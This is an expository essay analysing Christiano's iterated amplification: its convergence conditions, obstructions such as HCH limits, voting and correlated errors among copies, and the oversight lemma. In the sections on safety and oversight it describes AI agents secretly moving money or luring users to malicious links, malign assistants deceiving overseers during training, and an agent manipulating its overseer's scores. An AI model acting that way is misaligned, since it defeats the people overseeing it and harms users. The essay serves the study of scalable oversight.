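The assumption about suprema is also necessary. In the earlier single-scale example with a jump at one half and a ceiling of 0.9, only the ceiling satisfies g(c) ≤ c among the levels from a₀ up to it, yet the series converges to one half. Cousot and Cousot showed that iterating a monotone function reaches its fixed point even without this assumption if the iteration continues past each limit by restarting from the supremum. In the example, one more round from one half gives 0.9, but no developer can run infinitely many rounds of training and then another.

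### When there are finitely many levels

If there are finitely many levels, as on any real computer, an increasing sequence eventually stops changing, so every monotone g preserves the sequence's supremum. Christiano's original conditions are then enough, provided r is below the top.

To see why, suppose that the series has stopped at a level s below r. The candidates for our argument are the levels at or below r but not at or below s, and r is one of them. Since there are finitely many, we can choose a candidate c with no other candidate below it. Every level below c is then at or below s. By the crossing condition, some p below c has f(p) > c, and because p ≤ s, monotonicity gives f(s) > c. The ceiling is also at or above c, so the next agent must be at or above c. But s is not at or above c, so the series had not stopped. With continuous scores, we can't always choose such a c. In the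 first counterexample, every candidate has planning slightly above 0.5, and there is always another candidate with slightly less.

This version of the argument is valid, but it makes the crossing condition very hard to satisfy. If we round all the scores in the first counterexample to hundredths, the condition fails at exactly one level, (0.51, 0). Every agent below that level scores at most 0.50 in planning and 0 in checking, and H can't exceed 0.50 in planning with such an assistant. This one exception among more than 10,000 levels is enough to stop the series at (0.5, 0.5), although every agent in the series has some checking ability. To satisfy the condition everywhere, H would have to be able to improve the planning of an assistant that can't check anything.

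The requirement becomes absurd if a capability is a set of tasks, as Christiano suggests when he writes that the trained agent's capabilities should be roughly the "intersection" of the overseer's and the algorithm's. If every set of tasks counts as a level, the only level below a single task is the empty set. To cross the level of a single task, H must be able to do that task and at least one other with an assistant that can't do anything. This must be true of every task, so H could already do everything with a useless assistant, and amplification would be unnecessary.

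The repaired theorem requires much less. If an assistant can do every task that a₀ could, but not everything the algorithm can learn, then H with that assistant must be able to do at least one more task that the algorithm can learn.

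## First condition: amplification passes every level

No theorem about orderings can settle whether H and the assistants can always do at least one more task than the assistants alone, because that depends on how work can be divided. Christiano judged amplification less tractable than the other research problems he had outlined. He suggested that some people look for better ways to amplify an agent while others look for abilities that amplification can't produce.

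### Reachability and obstructions

*Capability amplification* begins with a class of agents that developers can implement efficiently, such as those that fit in a ten-layer neural network. An agent C in this class is reachable from A if H working with A is at least as good as C. C is also reachable from A through an intermediate agent B if B is reachable from A and C is reachable from B. Ideally, every agent in the class would be reachable from an agent that does nothing.

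Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who commented on the post, had expected a simpler definition, in which C is reachable from A if repeatedly amplifying A at some point gives a result at least as good as C. He then noticed that, under this definition, B can be reachable from A, and C from B, while C is not reachable from A.

The earlier series that goes from 20 to 45 and stays there shows how. An overseer at 45 is at least as good as an agent at 44, and amplifying an agent at 44 gives 69. Under the simpler definition, 44 is therefore reachable from 20 and 69 is reachable from 44, but 69 is not reachable from 20. Under Christiano's definition, 69 is reachable from 20 because the chain may go through the agent at 44.

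Chris Leong, another reader, objected that a developer would then need a way to find the weaker agent that amplifies well, and doubted that this was tractable. If amplification is monotonic, the developer doesn't need to search for one, because switching to a weaker agent never helps.

Shah also corrected Christiano's summary of a chain as one in which each agent is "no better than" the amplification of the previous one. This wording is too lenient, because an agent with a skill that the amplified overseer lacks may be impossible to rank against that overseer, and would then count as no better. The chain has to require that the amplified overseer is at least as good as the next agent.

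Some agents are unreachable from a₀ exactly when there is an obstruction with a₀ in its lower set. If some agents are unreachable, let the lower set contain a₀ and everything reachable from it, and let the higher set contain the rest. Amplification can't lead from the lower set to the higher one, because anything it led to would be reachable, so this division is an obstruction. Conversely, if an obstruction has a₀ in its lower set, nothing in its higher set is reachable from a₀.

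On a single scale, an obstruction at level c means that no agent below c lifts the overseer above c, so the crossing condition fails there. In the stalled run, the split between levels up to 50 and levels above 50 is an obstruction. A series can still pass a level c where the crossing condition fails if amplification lifts weaker agents exactly to c and then lifts an agent at c further.

When skills can't be ranked, obstructions are a better test than the crossing condition because they involve only agents that developers can build. The counterexample with a ceiling of (1, 0.5) met the crossing condition and still stalled. If the class is the agents at or below that ceiling, those with planning scores of 0.5 or less form the lower set of an obstruction, because H can't score above 0.5 in planning with any of them.

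### A question that takes too long to ask

Christiano gave one example of an obstruction that he could prove. Suppose H's brain contains a random function that assigns yes or no to every string of zeros and ones. Somebody reads a string to H at one digit per second, and H then gives the answer. There is no formula for the answers and no other way to get them.

If H has a day, H can listen to at most 86,400 digits. Consider the set of all agents that somebody could build using only the answers for strings up to that length. When H works with any number of copies of one of these agents, everything H and the copies contribute depends only on those answers, so the combined system is also in the set. The answer for a string of 86,401 digits is independent of the answers for all shorter strings, so every system in the set can only guess it.

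The function is an obstruction because it has no structure that H could use to divide the work. If it instead returned yes whenever the string contained an even number of ones, two copies could each count the ones in half the string and H could combine the counts.

How much this matters depends on what the function contains. If the answers are just noise, nobody needs them. If they encode details of what H values, Christiano thought the loss would be tolerable, because an agent could still understand that people want to avoid anything terrible and to stay in control of the agent, and it could learn the details later. The loss is more worrying if the function encodes how to act effectively, such as how to make accurate predictions, because an agent without it might lose out to one that had it.

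### A textbook that no author understands

In his other hard case, which has no proof, H again has one day, and must produce a very good textbook on general relativity without ever having encountered calculus. The obvious approach is for at least one copy of H to learn the theory and write it up. But there may be no sequence of lessons that could teach H general relativity in a day.

In Christiano's most powerful design for amplification, any copy can create further copies and question them. The copies share a large external memory, so they can refer one another to documents too long to read in a day, and they can run programs on its contents. One group could spend its day on a small part of calculus and leave notes for the next group.

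These tools deal with material too long for one person to read. It is less clear how they would deal with an idea too complicated for one person to grasp in the time available. The people working on the book about relativity would have to explain the theory correctly in every sentence, though none of them would ever understand it. Christiano wrote that "this sounds like a hard problem". He thought the most interesting obstruction in experiments with human groups was a concept slightly too complicated for any one member, and that the usual approaches to collaboration mostly ignore it.

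### Humans consulting HCH

We can ask, without training anything, what unlimited amplification would achieve. Amplifying an agent that does nothing gives H working alone. Amplifying the result gives H with assistants, each as good as H working alone, and amplifying again gives those assistants their own assistants. If every trained agent copied its overseer perfectly, each agent in the series would be equivalent to a tree of people one layer deeper than the previous agent's tree. With 1,000 consultations per person, a tree with three layers of assistants contains just over a billion people.

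Christiano argued that, under some technical assumptions, this sequence converges to a fixed point. The fixed point is very similar to HCH ("humans consulting HCH"), an endless tree of this kind. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) defines HCH as the fixed point of amplification when agents learn by imitation. Training would reach this fixed point only with infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite time.

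HCH is useful for finding obstructions. If its endless tree can't do a task, no series of perfect imitators that starts from nothing can reach an agent that does it. For the textbook case, the question is then whether people who each have one day and start without knowing calculus could write the book, however many of them there are.

The limit is less strict for the RL form of the scheme, because an agent that outperforms its overseer could take the series beyond HCH's capabilities. The 2017 argument can't be based on this possibility, since capability preservation sets only a minimum level of capability.

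### Problems the tree can solve

Evan Hubinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asked how hard a computational problem such a tree could solve. Computer scientists sort yes-or-no problems into classes by the resources a program needs to solve them. For problems in P, the program's number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n, the length of the question. PSPACE limits memory in the same way but not time. EXP allows exponentially many steps, such as 2ⁿ. Each class contains the one before it.

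Hubinger assumed that H can do any calculation in P and that training finds an agent that performs perfectly on its training objective. Under these assumptions, an agent that only imitates H stays within P. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020) proved that amplification can solve every problem in PSPACE. A follow-up the same year, *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, extended the result to EXP. "Weak" means that the people exchange only ordinary messages. If they can also pass tamper-proof pointers to documents of any size, amplification can solve every problem that a computer can solve at all.

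People with little time could do this by dividing up the work. The run of a program that takes 2ⁿ steps can be written as a grid, with a row for each step and a column for each memory cell. Each entry after the first row depends only on three neighbouring entries in the row above. When somebody asks H for one entry, H asks three assistants for those three entries and applies the program's rule. This is quick even if the grid is enormous, because n binary digits can identify any of 2ⁿ rows. H can read entries in the first row directly from the input. If every assistant follows the same procedure, the entry that contains the final answer is correct.

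Tiny pieces of work can add up to a huge calculation, even if none of them requires understanding the whole. The results are only lower bounds, so amplification may be able to solve more. But H has to know which program to run, and the proof doesn't explain how the people in the tree would find a program for designing a good transit system. No program computes the random function, so it is not a counterexample.

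The proof also doesn't account for how much training is needed. If each round of training gets one more row of the grid right, learning a program with 2⁴⁰ steps takes about a trillion rounds. And EXP contains problems that no program can solve in polynomial time, so an agent that has to answer quickly can't learn to solve them in general. Much of what Hubinger proved the tree can do is therefore above r for any realistic algorithm.

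### Understanding that nobody has

In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, published by MIRI in 2018, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky recalls asking Christiano what a large group of small agents would look like in practice. Christiano described people who live for a single day and pass messages to one another, with nobody seeing the whole picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after John Searle's thought experiment about an English speaker who replies in Chinese by following written rules, without understanding the language.

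Christiano had challenged Yudkowsky to name something such a group couldn't do. The agents in the group know arithmetic and are clever enough to learn algebra by the end of the day, but then they disappear. Yudkowsky chose the invention of Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that uses second derivatives, because there is no everyday metaphor for it. A second derivative can be explained as acceleration, but he thought no such picture would let someone who doesn't really understand calculus use the method in an engineering design.

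He ruled out success by having the agents operate a computer that runs an advanced AI program they don't understand. The grid argument shows that this is possible in principle, but he objected that the agents wouldn't understand how they were producing the result. If nobody in the group understands the method, nobody can tell whether the group is using it for good or ill, and the members' good intentions don't carry over to the group. Christiano agreed that well-meaning agents can carry out a dangerous optimisation process, and that "we're back to square one" if they do.

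Yudkowsky also doubted that the group would get very far. The first agents might be less capable than an average person, and he was not sure that people with an IQ of 90 and one day to live would ever invent fire or the wheel. He believed that a civilisation of long-lived Paul Christianos could do nice things, but Christiano had told him that training needs very many examples, and there wouldn't be enough if each one took a person a month.

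Yudkowsky also gave the example of a neural network that plays Go and chooses slightly better moves the longer it runs. If the improvement eventually stops, training a second network to reproduce the result of a long run, and then running that one for longer, won't get past that point, because nothing outside the network indicates which moves win. AlphaGo, the Go program Christiano had offered as a model for amplification, did have an outside signal, since the rules determine who won. Yudkowsky concluded that amplification works only if what we amplify would become very smart in the limit.

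Christiano accepted that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for an arbitrarily long time. He didn't consider this a strong objection, because he expected that even people who each have only a short time would eventually converge on good enough answers. He had no proof of this claim about HCH. He attributed his dispute with Yudkowsky to different views about how far people can break up cognitive work, and hoped to find simple tasks on which the two would predict different results. Hessian-free optimisation couldn't serve as a test in 2018, because inventing new algorithms was far beyond machine learning.

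### Work that people cannot describe

H can delegate a step only if H can describe it. In 2018 Christiano offered prizes for arguments that his scheme would fail, and one reader asked about creative insight. A solution may suddenly occur to someone who has thought about a problem for hours or years. Their brain has presumably been building concepts and searching through possibilities, but they can't observe how, so they can't split the process into questions for assistants. Hubinger lists the same risk. The scheme would fall short if hard tasks require flashes of insight that trees of people can't replicate.

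Christiano replied that if an RL agent can learn to behave creatively, amplification can produce creative behaviour, because H and the assistants can carry out a similar search by trial and error. But a blind search may turn up a solution that looks good and is harmful, which Christiano considered the hard part. The search may also take far too long, because the number of candidates can grow exponentially with their length. There are about a million strings of 20 binary digits and about a trillion of 40.

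Another reader suggested enlarging the search gradually. H and the assistants first search short strings exhaustively. Training on the results produces a fast agent that has learned where solutions tend to be, and H uses it to search longer strings. AlphaGo improved in a similar way, by training a network on the results of a search and then using the network to guide deeper searches.

The reader who had raised the objection answered that H can't see what the agent has learned. Suppose the agent has learned that some feature of the problem usually determines the first digit of the solution. To search strings one digit longer, H asks one copy to try those that start with 0 and another to try those that start with 1. Because H has already fixed the first digit, neither copy can use what the agent knows about it. H can get round this by first asking how likely each half is to contain a solution,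 provided that training has made the agent good at such estimates. This saves time whenever the agent's knowledge is reflected in the estimate, but nobody showed that enough of that knowledge would be.

### Experiments on dividing work

Christiano thought the most useful experiments at the time would amplify people, treating a person thinking for an hour as the weak agent and testing what a group of such people could do together. One question is whether a group can retain knowledge when no member stays for long. In *Crowd Memory* (2012), online workers collectively steered a character around a loop of rooms in the video game Half-Life 2. Each room had two buttons, and either one opened the next door. The experimenters told the initial workers which button to press. Over an hour, the crowd pressed that button more than 95% of the time, although the entire workforce turned over several times.

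The group's knowledge outlasted every member, but it was a single fact that each worker could easily remember, so the task was far easier than the relativity textbook task. The experimenters also counted a press as correct if it matched the previous one, so a crowd that switched to the wrong button and stuck with it would have scored almost as well.

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested people working with the language model GPT-5-mini. The model split each question into about nine subtasks on average, answered them, and rated its confidence in each answer from 0 to 1. People recruited online had to answer the subtasks with ratings below 0.8, about a fifth of the total, and could overrule the model on the rest. The model then combined the subtask answers into a final answer. The study used the 191 questions on which the model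 had been least confident, with 122 of them as the test set. Fifty-nine people took part in this condition, and others answered the same questions without help.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers on four of the eight sets of questions.

| Questions | People alone | Model alone | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Search (chains of facts) | 45 | 30 | 55 |
| QuALITY (reading long stories) | 37.5 | 62.5 | 62.5 |
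| Humanity's Last Exam (specialist questions) | 0 | 0 | 18.2 |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 50 | 33.3 | 8.3 |

To meet the crossing condition, delegation has to do better than the model alone, because amplification is supposed to improve on the assistant. It clearly did on chains of facts, where people could look up each link separately. The gain on Humanity's Last Exam came from only two questions. On the long stories, delegation only matched the model, which is unsurprising because the model had answered nearly all the subtasks itself.

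Only one of the twelve GPQA questions got a correct answer, a chemical synthesis with sequential steps. Most of the others required combining several kinds of expert evidence at once, for example to work out a molecule's structure and symmetry. This is the study's closest example of the textbook case. But the participants were not scientists, so lack of knowledge may explain the failures just as well as the splitting does. The correct option was also always listed first, which may have helped the people who worked alone.

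On three further sets, the task was to read a conversation or a record of an AI agent's actions and judge whether the AI was behaving suspiciously. People working alone judged 57%, 17% and 100% of the cases correctly. With delegation, every answer was wrong. In one conversation, an AI tutor was trying to get a user to click on a malicious link, and GPT-5-mini divided the case into ten subtasks about gardening. In another, an agent secretly moved money to an unauthorised account. The model produced 14 subtasks about spreadsheets and payments, answered them all confidently and passed none to a person. No subtask in either case was about whether the AI was acting suspiciously.

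People may still be able to divide up the detection of deception. GPT-5-mini chose the subtasks here, whereas in iterated amplification H chooses them, and a person with the original question in mind would probably not have dropped it. But H chooses only the first split. If the pieces are still too large, the assistants have to split them again, and they may drop the original question in the same way.

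Over the whole test set, individual participants were right 28.4% of the time working alone and about 26% with delegation. The gains and losses from delegating roughly cancelled out, so an overseer would benefit only by knowing when to delegate.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, tried a better version of delegation. Their Gemini assistant had to state the overall objective and explain how each subtask related to it. It could split unresolved subtasks again, and a person reviewed the final answer. On 3,957 questions, the majority answer of people working this way was right 64.5% of the time, compared with 62.5% without help and about 63.4% for Gemini alone.

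Delegation helped people slightly on average, and they did better on questions that Gemini got right when it worked alone. But on questions that Gemini got wrong alone, their accuracy fell from 36.2% without help to 21.8% with delegation. One reason may be that Gemini left them little to do. On a set of questions about different cultures, it had already filled in 96% of the subtask answers.

Always choosing correctly between Gemini's answer and the unassisted people's would have given 76.6% accuracy, much more than they achieved together. The people evidently knew things that Gemini didn't, but this way of working together made little use of that knowledge. A different procedure might do better, and an obstruction always depends on the procedure. To show that no form of amplification can do a task, one would have to rule out every way of organising the work, as Christiano did for the random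 function.

### Levels up to the ceiling

As on the single scale, amplification need not pass any level above r. Reachability makes this weaker requirement exact. Let the class be the agents the RL algorithm can produce, all of which are at or below r, and suppose a chain b₁, b₂, … leads from a₀ to r within this class.

Both H with a₀ and r are at least as good as b₁, so by capability preservation a₁ is too. By monotonicity, H with a₁ is at least as good as H with b₁, which is at least as good as b₂, so a₂ is at least as good as b₂. The same reasoning applies at each later link, so the series reaches r in at most as many rounds as the chain has links.

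This proof works whether or not skills can be ranked, and it needs no assumption about suprema. In general, no weaker condition is enough, because if training preserves no more than the minimum, any series that reaches r is a chain of this kind.

The random function is barely an obstruction when amplification is compared with r, because an algorithm trained on the function's correct answers could memorise the strings it had seen but would do no better than chance on new ones. If no learning algorithm in 2018 could have invented Hessian-free optimisation, the series didn't have to be able to either, but it has to once an algorithm can learn to make such inventions from a correct reward. Christiano said much the same about creative insight. He was content for amplification not to solve a task if an RL agent couldn't solve it.

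This condition could fail for abilities that an algorithm could learn from the correct reward but that H and the assistants can't put together from smaller pieces. A correct reward can contain information that nobody in the tree has. In Go this isn't a problem, because H knows the rules and can have the assistants play out a position to see who wins. But suppose the task is to choose treatments for a disease, and a treatment's effects appear only after five years. An algorithm rewarded for the patients' actual health could learn which treatments work. Copies of H couldn't learn this through discussion, however long, unless somebody gave them the patients' records.

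## Second condition: a better assistant gives a better overseer

Suppose the assistants do get the patients' records. They can now answer questions they couldn't before, and H should do better with their help. Monotonicity requires at least that H never does worse with a better assistant. The proof relies on this when the series skips the assistant that would have lifted H above a given level, because a better assistant then has to lift H instead.

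There is a simple argument that a better assistant can give a better overseer. If H asks the better assistant the same questions and uses the replies in the same way, and every reply is at least as good, then the overseer should be at least as good too. But an assistant that is more capable overall may give some worse replies, and H may check its replies less carefully because it is usually right.

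### Rare errors multiply

Suppose H consults the assistant 1,000 times during a task, and a single bad reply spoils the result. If each reply independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being bad, the chance that every reply is good is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. H therefore fails about 63% of the time.

A simpler assistant might refuse all the hard questions but fail only once in 100,000 calls. On a task that needs only easy questions, H would fail about 1% of the time with this assistant. Most tests of capability measure what an agent can usually do, so they would rank the simpler assistant lower, and monotonicity is false under that ranking.

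We could count reliability as part of capability, so that neither assistant ranks above the other. But then amplification may not improve the agents, because it can make them less reliable, and errors can grow from one level of ALBA's hierarchy to the next. If training copies the overseer's failure rate exactly and every overseer makes 1,000 consultations, a failure rate of one in a trillion rises to one in a billion after the first round, one in a million after the second, one in a thousand after the third, and 63% after the fourth.

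In many real tasks a bad reply does less harm, because H can notice it or do without it. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared 260 configurations of AI agents on tasks such as web research and software repair. Groups whose members worked separately, with nobody checking their output, amplified errors by a factor of 17.2. Errors still grew when a central agent checked the work, but by a factor of 4.4. These factors may not apply to an amplified overseer, because the groups and single agents in the study had the same computing budget, whereas Hᴬ gets far more than A.

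Training can also remove errors. Suppose H scores good answers 1 and bad answers 0, but reverses a random 1% of the scores. A good answer then earns 0.99 on average and a bad one 0.01, so an agent that maximises its average reward will always give the good answer. Christiano pointed out that RL has this advantage over imitation, although an imperfect RL algorithm would still leave some errors.

Richard Möhn, an independent researcher, tested how overseer failures affect a small version of the supervised-learning system from 2018. In *Training a tiny SupAmp model on easy tasks*, he reports that the agent learned to be more reliable than its amplified overseer. He called this encouraging but wrote that such a small experiment yields few insights. Neither his result nor the RL argument helps if H misjudges the same question every time, because the reward for that question is then always wrong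 and training teaches the mistake.

### Voting among copies

In October 2016, Christiano proposed a remedy he called reliability amplification. Three copies of the agent discuss a decision and each propose an action. Each copy then votes for all the proposals it approves of, and the system picks at random among those with the most votes. If each copy fails independently 1% of the time, two or more of the three fail only about 0.03% of the time.

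When one copy fails, the two good copies have to recognise that each other's proposals are better than the bad one. If they can't, the system picks the bad proposal a third of the time, and the overall failure rate is still about 1%. Recognising the better proposals is harder than ordinary error correction, where all the working copies produce the same output. Two good copies may propose different plans, and once the group takes the first step of one plan, only the copy that thought of it may know how to continue. Christiano proposed that the copies agree on a plan that any of them could carry out. This discussion leaves them less time for the task, so the group may lose some capability as it becomes more reliable.

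Voting keeps up with the growth of errors only if the initial failure rate is low enough. Suppose that H puts each of 1,000 questions to three copies and that the vote fails only when at least two copies do. If each copy fails with a small probability ε, the vote fails with probability about 3ε², and H's whole task fails with probability about 3,000ε². This is lower than ε only if ε is below about 1 in 3,000. Starting from 1 in 1,000, the failure rate rises to 0.3%, then 2.6%, then 87%. Starting from 1 in 10,000, it falls to 0.003% and then to 0.0003%. H can get below the threshold by using more copies, so with independent errors the problem is mainly the extra computation.

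In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used voting by language models to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs. With 20 disks, the solution takes 1,048,575 moves, and the system made every one correctly. For each move, it kept asking a model until one answer was a set number of votes ahead of every other.

In this analysis, if a model is right 99% of the time and has only one tempting wrong answer, requiring a lead of three votes reduces the error rate to about one in a million per move. The chance of finishing without an error would still be only about one in three. Requiring a lead of four votes raises that chance to about 99%.

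This is good evidence that errors need not accumulate over a long task, but the puzzle suits voting unusually well. Meyerson and colleagues divided the task into moves themselves, and each move had one right answer that the system could match exactly. They also required that no wrong answer be more likely than the right one. They discarded badly formatted replies, partly because bad formatting might be a sign of errors that several samples would share.

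### Copies make the same mistakes

Voting can't remove an error that every copy makes. Suppose an assistant fails once in 1,000 calls, and one in ten of these failures comes from a question that all copies get wrong. Even with unlimited voters, the failure rate is still 1 in 10,000 per question, and H fails nearly 10% of tasks that take 1,000 consultations.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues measured how often coding agents fail together. They gave 55 real software problems to 30 workers, each with four rounds to produce a fix. Half the workers used Claude Sonnet and half used the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Workers also received different feedback on their previous attempt: nothing, the attempted fix, or the fix and the tests it had failed. Each combination of model and feedback had five workers. A problem counted as solved if the worker's code passed at least 60% of the tests.

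On 23 of the 55 problems, or 42% (95% confidence interval 29% to 55%), a majority of the workers failed. The average worker failed 36% of the problems. If all the workers had failed independently at that rate, a majority would have failed on fewer than one problem in ten. Every round included at least one problem that all 30 workers failed.

The difference between 42% and 36% could be due to chance, so it doesn't show that voting is worse than relying on one worker. Haiku also solved fewer than half the problems, so half the voters were poor ones. The researchers wrote their own scoring program, and an early version rejected 23 of 50 fixes known to be correct. They traced the rejections to five causes, fixed the two that affected more than one problem, and rebuilt the set of problems. The new set favours software that their program could score, so it may be easier than the full benchmark.

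The study's main caveat was that both models came from one company and ran with little randomness, so the pool was about as uniform as it could be. This makes the study more relevant to iterated amplification, where H consults copies of a single agent. But H has an advantage over these voters, because H can approach a question from different directions by splitting it in different ways.

Using agents from different companies might not help much either. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven model families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, and the best single model on 71.8%. Nine judges of the same quality with independent errors would have been right on about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, but if their errors had been independent, the expected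 number would have been less than one. By a standard formula for correlated samples, the nine votes contained about as much information as 2.2 independent ones.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested a much larger pool of 67 models from 21 providers. Every model was wrong on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, so no method that selects one of the models' answers can succeed on them. But H can do more than select, and might combine partial results into an answer that no assistant gave.

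Even when one model in the pool has the right answer, a vote may miss it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, less than the best model's 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

Shared errors threaten monotonicity most directly if they become more common as assistants improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to agree when they were wrong. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found a similar trend with a measure that corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone.

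This could make a better assistant less useful. Suppose one assistant errs on 1% of questions, with errors independent between copies, so that a majority vote among three copies errs on 0.03%. A better assistant errs on only 0.5%, but a tenth of its errors are common to all copies and the rest are independent. The vote then errs on nearly 0.06%, about twice as often. These numbers are invented, and both studies compared different models, not copies of one model. Nobody has shown that copies of a stronger model share a larger fraction of their errors, but monotonicity requires any such effect to be small enough that H still oversees better with the better assistant.

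### A persuasive assistant

A wrong reply can do more damage if it comes from an assistant that H has learned to trust. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people judge the answers of a model they know is usually right. In the first of two studies, 192 people each answered four two-option questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. They answered first alone and then again after talking to a language model whose own answers were right 75% of the time.

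People were right 55% of the time alone and 71% after a conversation with the model, but they would have done better to accept its answer every time. They moved towards the model's answer even when it was wrong, although less than when it was right. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both options. This made them more accurate on the questions the model got wrong, but not significantly more accurate overall.

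The other study gave people more time and independent sources. Each of 106 people answered 48 questions, with about 20 minutes of online research for each. They all saw GPT-4's answers, which were again right 75% of the time, and half also received the model's suggestions for what to look up. Accuracy was 73% with the suggestions and 74% without them. Ten people who did the research with no AI help also averaged 73%, and two of them scored higher than all 106 assisted participants.

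Doing research made the assisted participants more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong. The same was true of a group paid a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Participants may have found support for one of the model's claims and taken it as support for the conclusion.

Ten people are too few for a precise comparison, and participants in this study judged a finished answer, whereas H would ask many smaller questions. The experiments also didn't compare a weaker assistant with a stronger one, so they don't test monotonicity directly. An experiment by Khan and colleagues (2024), which Recchia and colleagues cite, comes closer. An AI consultant argued for the correct answer in half the cases and for the wrong one in the other half. Judges agreed more often with stronger consultants, which made the judges less accurate.

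### Why performance depends on safety

The consultants in that experiment argued for wrong answers because the researchers had told them to. An agent in the series might do the same because it has its own aims. A more capable agent would then be better at finding arguments that H can't fault, and H might do worse with it than with a weaker but honest one. Monotonicity is plausible only if the assistants are trying to help, which is roughly the safety claim about them.

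Malign agents might still reach the ceiling, for example by helping H with every task during training and turning against their users afterwards. But we would have no good reason to expect them to, so the argument for performance has to assume that the safety claim is true, or at least that any malign agents help honestly during training.

We could instead define an agent's capability as how well H does with its help. On a single scale, this makes monotonicity true by definition, because a deceptive agent counts as having low capability however clever it is. But training would then have to produce agents that H can use well, so the same problem would arise under the third condition.

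Reliability amplification doesn't remove the overseer's dependence on the assistant. Christiano assumed that the copies have roughly equal abilities, so that two good ones can counter a bad one. This is reasonable for copies of one agent, but H has to use what they say, and later agents in the series are supposed to be much more capable than H. If most of the copies are malign, voting makes a bad answer more likely.

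The danger is greater when the scheme trains one agent continuously and lets H consult that same agent. Christiano noticed that the agent could influence H's scores so that they reward further manipulation. He suggested that H sometimes judge without the agent's help or consult an older copy. An older copy is less capable, so this precaution gives H a weaker assistant to make H's judgement more trustworthy.

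### Monotonicity on average

Since a better assistant can make H worse at some tasks, we might require only that it not make H worse on average. We would score every agent and overseer by average performance over a fixed set of tasks, and require that switching to an assistant with a higher average never lowers H's average. This is monotonicity on a single scale, so the earlier proof applies. If the other two conditions also hold for averages and the ceiling is below the top of the scale, the series reaches the highest average that the algorithm can learn to achieve.

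The proof still works with small losses. If a better assistant never lowers H's average by more than one point, the series still reaches the ceiling as long as amplification can cross every level up to the ceiling by more than one point. Occasional bad replies might lower H's average by no more than a point, but a capable assistant that deliberately misled H could lower it by far more.

An agent can reach the highest average score without matching the best agent at every task. For example, an agent that scores 90% in programming and 70% in medicine has the same average as one with the scores reversed, but a hospital would prefer the second.

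An assistant's usefulness to H also depends on how its errors are spread across tasks, which its average accuracy doesn't show. Suppose an assistant fails on exactly one question in 1,000, always on the same subject, and H's tasks still take 1,000 questions each. The assistant spoils 0.1% of the tasks if all the questions on that subject belong to one task in every thousand, but it spoils every task if each includes one such question. Monotonicity on average would require H to do equally well in both cases, because the assistant's average is the same.

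We could avoid this by comparing two assistants only when one is at least as good as the other at every task, and still requiring only that H's average not fall. This condition is easier to satisfy, but the proof can't use it in every round. After one round we would know only that H's average had not fallen. The next agent might be worse than the last at some tasks, and then the condition would not apply to those two agents.

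## Third condition: training keeps what the overseer can do

H's gains from working with an assistant last only one round unless training passes them on to the next agent. Christiano's third condition (2017) is that reward learning produces an agent whose capabilities are at least the infimum of the overseer's and the RL algorithm's, "even if we train robustly".

Robust training aims to keep an agent benign in situations that its training didn't cover, for example by searching for inputs that make it misbehave and training on them. Such precautions can make the agent less capable. For instance, image classifiers trained to withstand deliberately altered pictures usually make more mistakes on ordinary ones. The third condition requires that the precautions not take away any ability that the overseer has and the algorithm can learn.

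Christiano allowed the agent to be incompetent in unfamiliar situations, as long as it stayed benign. This could stall the series, because H will ask the agent new kinds of question in the next round. If a₁ has practised only on whole questions about salt and sugar, and H asks it how people quantify solubility, a₁ may be a useless assistant even though it does as well as its overseer on every question it was trained on. The training questions therefore have to include the kinds that H will ask later.

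The condition also treats what the overseer can do and what the overseer can reward as the same thing. The level f(a) measures how well H does a task, but the RL algorithm receives only H's scores. H could do the task and then score the agent's answer by how closely it matches H's own. An agent with full marks would then be as good as H. But if the answer is long, nearly all the agent's early attempts will score zero, and the agent gets no extra reward for finding a better answer than H's. H will usually want to judge answers on their merits instead, and whether the condition holds then depends on how good H's judgements are.

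### The oversight lemma

ALBA, Christiano's 2016 algorithm, relied on an oversight lemma, according to which a benign overseer who is more capable than an agent can train it to act well. The reasoning is roughly this:

1. The overseer is more capable than the agent, and so can judge the consequences of any action at least as well as the agent can.
2. The overseer rates each action by how good its consequences seem likely to be.
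3. Training produces an agent that takes the action with the highest rating, as far as the algorithm can learn to find it.
4. That action is about as good as the best one the overseer could have chosen.

Christiano considered the last step the weakest, because an agent that picks the action the overseer rates highest may pick one that the overseer has misjudged.

Ordinary errors of judgement do limited damage. Suppose the agent picks the answer H rates highest out of 1,000. The answers' real quality follows a bell curve, and H's errors are independent of quality and just as widely spread. On average, half of the chosen answer's apparent lead over the average answer is error, but it is still about 2.3 standard deviations better than average, compared with 3.2 if H made no errors.

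Rare, large errors are worse. Suppose a question has a million possible answers, and H rates them all correctly except for one harmful answer, which gets the highest score. H would almost never find this error by checking answers at random, but an agent that always gives the top-rated answer would give the harmful one every time.

Step 1 can also fail, because an overseer that is more capable overall may not know everything the agent knows. After millions of scored attempts, an agent may have learned that a certain action works even though no one can explain why. H, by contrast, judges each attempt afresh. If H rejects every action that H can't explain, the agent loses such useful habits, but if H approves these actions on trust, H may also approve some that only look good. Consulting the record of past attempts would help H, but someone would then have to work out what the record shows.

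### Imitation and approval

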